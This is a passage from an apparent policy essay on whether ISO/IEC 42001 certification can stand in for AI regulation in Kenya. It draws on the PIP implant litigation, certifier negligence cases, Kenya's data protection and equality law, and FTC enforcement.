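Certified firms can also have reasons to support a law. Prakash notes that a technologically advanced firm may welcome strict rules that raise costs for its rivals. A Kenyan bank that already pays for an AI management system might want digital lenders to have to pay for one too. This could help a bill pass, although the bank would presumably lobby for a law that requires what it already does.

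### How accounting standards became law

Accounting shows how a voluntary standard can become law. Professional accountancy bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write common rules for company accounts. The committee could not compel any company to use them, but by the end of the century many large firms did, because foreign investors wanted accounts they could compare.

In 2002 the EU passed a regulation that required its listed companies to use international accounting standards in their group accounts from 2005. *Public Law and Private Regulators in the Global Legal Space* lists this among several examples of public bodies adopting private rules. The EU still has to approve each standard before it applies, and when it approved one on financial instruments in 2004, it left out parts that European banks disliked.

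After years of voluntary use, accountants knew the rules by 2005, auditors had practised applying them and investors understood the results. The law then bound the companies that had not adopted them, and national authorities that already supervised listed companies could enforce it. ISO/IEC 42001 could prepare Kenya in a similar way if the government set up an authority in the meantime.

American regulators took an interest in ISO 14001 within a few years of its publication. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) includes three case studies of the standard's emergence as a regulatory tool. It also recommends changes to ISO's membership, which is relevant to regulators because officials who use a private standard have reason to care who wrote it.

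An accounting standard contains rules for the figures themselves, so two companies with the same lease should report it in much the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable rules, so the drafters of a Kenyan statute based on it would have to add their own limits, such as a maximum approval gap.

### What the PIP victims could get from a certifier

A standard gives an injured person no claim against anyone. An instructive case is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women in more than 60 countries received PIP implants, some of which ruptured.

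EU law required an approved private body to check the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. Its auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. They never tested the implants or examined business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. PIP staff hid evidence of the non-medical silicone before each visit.

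French government inspectors uncovered the fraud during an unannounced visit in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP went out of business the same year, and a French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

The women then had to find someone who could pay. PIP had no money, and its insurance had a low ceiling and covered only women who had their operations in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law on nationality discrimination did not prevent that restriction. France's public health insurance paid to remove implants, but this depended on the state's decision to pay and on a health system able to do it, and it did not compensate women for their suffering.

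That left patients to pursue the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

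In France, TÜV Rheinland won some cases and lost others. In 2017 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay provisional compensation of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that it had been negligent. So women with the same implants, relying on the same audits, got different results depending on the country and the court, and even those who won waited years.

An AI certifier would be harder to sue. TÜV Rheinland was carrying out a task under EU medical device law, and the Court of Justice accepted that the task was meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on such legal duties in 2020, when it accepted in another case that a certifier could in principle be liable. A certification body that audits the Nairobi lender has no such statutory task. It has a contract with the lender, and the applicants are not parties to it.

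An applicant could still claim that the certification body was negligent, but she would first have to show that it owed her a duty of care. Kenyan judges often consider English decisions, and two from the 1990s reached different conclusions about such a duty. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the owners of the cargo. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured in a crash.

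Courts are generally more willing to protect people from injury than from financial loss. A pedestrian hit by a certified robot might therefore have a reasonable case against its certifier. A woman who did not get a loan would probably fail, especially if she had never seen the certificate. The families of workers who died in the certified Karachi factory had a much stronger moral claim than she would, but they struggled to get anything from its certifier.

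### What existing law can supply

A country without an AI regulator usually has courts, consumer law and some kind of data protection authority. These can provide much of what a certificate lacks, although most act only after harm has occurred.

Kenya's Data Protection Act requires a lender to tell an applicant when software alone made a decision about her. She can then ask the lender to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, and a lender could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

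European judges have made that kind of avoidance harder. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The court decided the case under general data protection law, before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems applied. The ruling does not bind Kenya, but the Kenyan provision is similar enough for a judge to find the reasoning useful.

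The Data Protection Act also requires an impact assessment where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must submit the assessment to the Data Commissioner in advance, a step ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. The Commissioner can investigate complaints, audit data controllers and order a lender to change its practice. People who suffer damage from a breach of the Act are entitled to compensation, which can cover distress as well as financial loss.

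The Commissioner has used these powers against digital lenders. In 2023 the Office fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, almost 3 million shillings for using people's contact details to send threatening messages. Borrowers notice this kind of debt collection at once, but a biased model would take more skill to investigate. The fines are also modest. The maximum for a company is 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a lender with a turnover of 100 million would risk only 1 million.

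**Equality law.** Kenya's constitution forbids both the state and private parties from discriminating, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include sex. Indirect discrimination generally means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, and the lender's use of its model could fit that definition. A court can declare a practice unlawful, order it to stop and award compensation. Other people and organisations can bring a case in the public interest, so a women's group would not need an applicant willing to sue.

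The constitution does not specify how large a gap in approval rates is too large. Judges would have to decide whether the lender had a good enough reason for its 12-point gap, probably after hearing from statisticians. The claimants would also need the lender's data, and might have to persuade the court to order its release. But unlike a certificate, one successful case could establish a rule that binds lenders who never applied for certification.

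Most consumer laws forbid misleading claims, including claims about certificates. A lender that advertises itself as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" when the certificate covers only its chatbot could already be breaking Kenyan law. Kenya's Competition Authority can investigate such claims, but correcting the advertisement would not reverse a loan refusal.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used consumer protection law against both a privacy certifier and a company that used AI. In 2014 it accused the certifier, TRUSTe, of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, particularly in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

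The United States had no AI regulator in either year. The FTC relied on a general ban from the 1930s on unfair and deceptive practices, and had the investigators and lawyers to enforce it. A small consumer agency with the same legal powers might never have found out how Rite Aid's system worked.

Most of these legal routes depend on someone knowing that something has gone wrong. Data protection law also applies only to personal data, so it would offer little help if software mismanaged a city's water supply or misjudged the load on a bridge. A certificate would not give residents a legal claim either. A negligence case might compensate them after an accident, but someone would need legal power to inspect the system beforehand.

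For the Nairobi lender, the certificate and existing law could work well together. The Data Commissioner could demand the records that the standard requires, including the manager's acceptance of the 12-point gap. Those records might not exist without the standard, and a rejected applicant could not get them from the certification body.
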